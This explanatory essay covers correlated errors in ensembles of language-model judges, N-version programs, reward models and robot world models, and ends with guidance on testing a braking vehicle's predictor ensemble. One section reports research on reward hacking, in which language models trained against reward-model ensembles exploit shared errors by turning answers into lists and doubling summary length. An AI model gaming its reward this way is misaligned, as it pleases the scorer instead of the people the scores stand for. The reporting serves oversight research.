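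Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli counted an answer as correct if it was the most common one among 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 29 of these. Independent models with the same accuracy would almost never have all given the same wrong answer. People may have disagreed about some of the 29, but Kohli found that item difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall.

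Choosing more varied models helps somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.53 between language-model judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. At those correlations, 21 judges from the same family would provide about as much evidence as 1.8 independent judges, and 21 from different families about as much as 2.7. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, the prompt or the training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

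The formula can still make an ensemble look better than it is. An engineer has to estimate ρ from cases where she knows the right answer, and ρ may be higher in conditions she hasn't tested. The formula also leaves out any constant error that all the models share, like that of the bathroom scale that read two kilograms too high. Averaging can't remove such an error, as *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves for models that score a language model's answers.

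### Shared errors in programs and language models

Engineers had a similar hope for ordinary software. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the computer takes a majority vote of the results. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program first had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

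All 27 programs were right more than 99 percent of the time, and six never failed. If the programs had failed independently at the observed rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests, but they did so on 1,255. Some shared mistakes were about geometry. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, so they may have made the same mistakes because they found the same parts of the problem difficult. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how people develop the programs would not do much to prevent such failures.

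Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other programs. Their result is relevant again because language models have made it cheap to write many versions of a program, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports.

Language models also often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. More accurate models made more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for models from the same company.

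Two very accurate models will often agree just because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with the measure:

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two independent models that are each right on 90 percent of yes-or-no questions will agree on 82 percent of them, because both will be right on 81 percent and both wrong on 1 percent. If two models with that accuracy actually agree on 91 percent, the score is the 9 points of extra agreement divided by the 18 points possible, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues' full version also uses the probability each model gives to each answer. Among 130 models, the more capable ones again made more similar mistakes.

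Models do not always fail together. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of the models tested answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, so they could have all agreed on a wrong answer on at most 1.6 percent. But a majority vote of 15 models was right only 84.3 percent of the time, less often than the best single model, at 90.5 percent. Having the right answer somewhere among the models' answers is much less useful when the models disagree and nobody knows which one is right.

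### When a planner looks for shared errors

Multiple-choice questions stay the same whatever the models answer, but a planner searches for actions that its models score highly. It may therefore find the cases in which all of them overestimate how well an action will turn out.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied this problem in reward models, which predict how much people will like a language model's answers. Developers train a language model to score highly on a reward model, and the language model may exploit the reward model's errors, which is known as reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained the reward models on general text with five random seeds. They then trained each result on human preferences, again with five seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

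In one summarization test, they generated several summaries and kept the one with the highest score. A larger reward model judged whether it was better than an ordinary summary from the same language model:

| Reward model used to choose | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
| Five models with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five models with different pretraining | 90.0% |

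Ensembles reduced reward hacking, especially when their members differed from an earlier stage of training, but did not eliminate it. In one set of human preference data, about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After a language model was trained with an ensemble, about half of its answers were lists. In another task, summaries became twice as long. All the members rewarded these features, so even combining their scores cautiously would not have revealed the problem.

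Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found something similar in world models that compress camera images into a short internal description. They started simulated robots in unfamiliar states and had the models predict 50 steps ahead without new images. Disagreement among five predictors began high but soon fell to the level for familiar states, while the predicted body positions moved further from the true ones. The predictions seemed to drift towards situations common in training. The models also predicted higher rewards than the robots would have received, so a planner might have selected these mistaken futures.

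### A slippery floor

The closest experiment to the engineer's wet road is by Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*. They trained three predictors for a simulated robot that pushes a T-shaped block. All three used the same image-processing network and predicted one step ahead from the last three real camera images. Khan and Šiljak then changed the physics partway through 200 runs and compared each run with an identical one without the change:

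| Change | Error in predicted position | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 times as large | 0.77 times as large |
| More friction between robot and block | 1.45 times as large | 1.07 times as large |

On the slippery floor, the predictions became much worse and the predictors agreed more. Changing the lighting, which did not affect how the block moved, increased disagreement to 1.13 times its usual level.

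Khan and Šiljak also set an alarm to go off when disagreement was unusually high. It went off in 5 percent of normal runs and only 2 percent of runs on the slippery floor. If the initial probability of a slippery floor is 0.1, an alarm lowers it to 0.002/(0.002 + 0.045), or about 0.04. The percentages come from 200 runs and would change with better-trained predictors, so this exact figure isn't reliable. But in this experiment, an engineer would have been wrong to take a quiet alarm as evidence of a normal floor.

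All the training recordings had the same friction. On the normal floor, the block moved only while the robot was pushing it, so a predictor could do well from the current image and the action alone. To check whether the predictors used the block's earlier motion, Khan and Šiljak replaced the two older images with copies of the current one. The errors barely changed, even while the block was sliding. Their predictors had received only about 5 percent as much training as the original, fully trained model on which they were based, but that model's errors barely changed either.

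The fixed friction was an undischarged idealization that no one had written into the model as an assumption. Khan and Šiljak conclude that more varied random starts would not have helped, because predictors that don't represent a change in friction "have nothing to disagree about". Training on floors with different friction would probably fix this case, but developers would have to know in advance that friction might change.

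### What disagreement can detect

In familiar conditions, Khan and Šiljak's predictors tended to disagree more when they were more wrong. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.56 for predictions one step ahead, but fell to 0.22 by the fifteenth step of an imagined plan. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the predictions by disagreement and by error gave the same order, and 0 that the two orders were unrelated.

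Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, also found that disagreement indicates error near the training data and becomes less informative further away. Khan and Šiljak cite a correlation of 0.678 for five of Vakalis's predictors when a trained controller chose the actions. When the actions were random, the correlation was 0.027, which is not clearly different from zero.

Ensembles can also detect some unfamiliar situations. Berger and colleagues gave an ensemble a simulated robot's body position and speed instead of camera images. When the robot started from an unfamiliar state, the ensemble's predictions became unstable and its members disagreed strongly, so a planner could have detected the problem. This was an illustration based on selected runs, but they cite earlier studies in which disagreement was informative for such models.

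Singh obtained an even higher rank correlation, 0.90, for predictions up to 100 steps ahead with RWM-U's released model. The spread was much too small, though. If it were an accurate standard deviation, about 68 percent of the errors would be smaller than it, but only 4.6 percent were. One reason is that RWM-U averages the five members' predictions after every step and gives them all this average as their next input, which prevents their differences from building up. When Singh let each member continue from its own prediction, the figure rose to 33 percent.

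A planner could therefore use RWM-U's disagreement to judge which of two plans has the less reliable prediction, but it would have to correct the spread before using it as a safety margin. Singh multiplied the spread by a separate factor for each number of steps, which corrected the 68 percent figure on the released recordings. Large errors were still more common than the corrected spread implied, and results were mixed on recordings that a model had not trained on.

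Even an accurate measure of prediction error may be a poor measure of danger. Wang's simulated robot had to cross an area with twelve obstacles, some of them moving. It collided in 26 percent of runs without a penalty for disagreement among the models, and in 34 percent with a strong penalty. Wang thinks the penalty steered the robot towards places where its movements were predictable, some of which were close to obstacles. Replacing disagreement with the predicted distance to the nearest obstacle cut collisions to 1 percent, and replacing it with a small network trained on past collisions cut them to 14 percent. Wang expects disagreement to work better where the robot can observe everything relevant and small changes have small effects.

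Developers can make the members differ on purpose, as Eisenstein and colleagues did by repeating the pretraining. Singh trained five complete networks with no shared parts, which roughly halved the ratio of error to spread at 100 steps. But these networks had 3.5 times as many parameters in total, which may explain some of the difference. Developers could also use different image-processing networks, or have members estimate friction from how objects have just moved. Estimating friction this way changes what the members can learn about the world, and Khan and Šiljak think problems like the slippery floor need that kind of change.

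### Testing the vehicle's ensemble

Suppose the engineer now trains five networks on recordings of her vehicle braking, and all five predict that it will stop from 12 m/s within 20 m. If the recordings all come from dry roads, this agreement could at most support a claim about similar roads. Strong disagreement among the networks would be a good reason to slow down, but if they agree, she still needs evidence for the linking premise.

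To get that evidence, she should record new stops on wet roads, with heavy loads and with worn tyres, and keep them out of the training data. She should then count how often all five networks predict a safe stop and the vehicle fails to make one, and estimate ρ separately for each condition. If ρ is 0.2 on dry roads and 0.9 on wet roads, her five networks are equivalent to about 2.8 independent networks on dry roads but only 1.1 on wet roads.

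Before the engineer lets disagreement control the speed, she should test whether it is higher before failed stops than before successful ones. In Wang's experiment, a randomly chosen state that led to a collision had a 60 percent chance of showing more disagreement than one that didn't, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Wang would have rejected the measure on this test alone. The engineer also has to count separate stops, because 50 measurements from one stop are not 50 independent tests. Singh's 10,000 rows of robot data contained only 20 separate stretches long enough to test predictions over 400 steps.

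Finally, she can keep comparing predictions with what happens on the road. On Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor, the gap between the predicted image and the real one roughly doubled while disagreement fell. She can measure this gap only after the vehicle has acted, so she should check it while the vehicle is still moving slowly. If the networks predict that the vehicle will stop from 3 m/s in 0.9 m and it takes 1.5 m, the road is probably wet, and the vehicle should not speed up to 12 m/s even if all five networks agree that it can stop in time.
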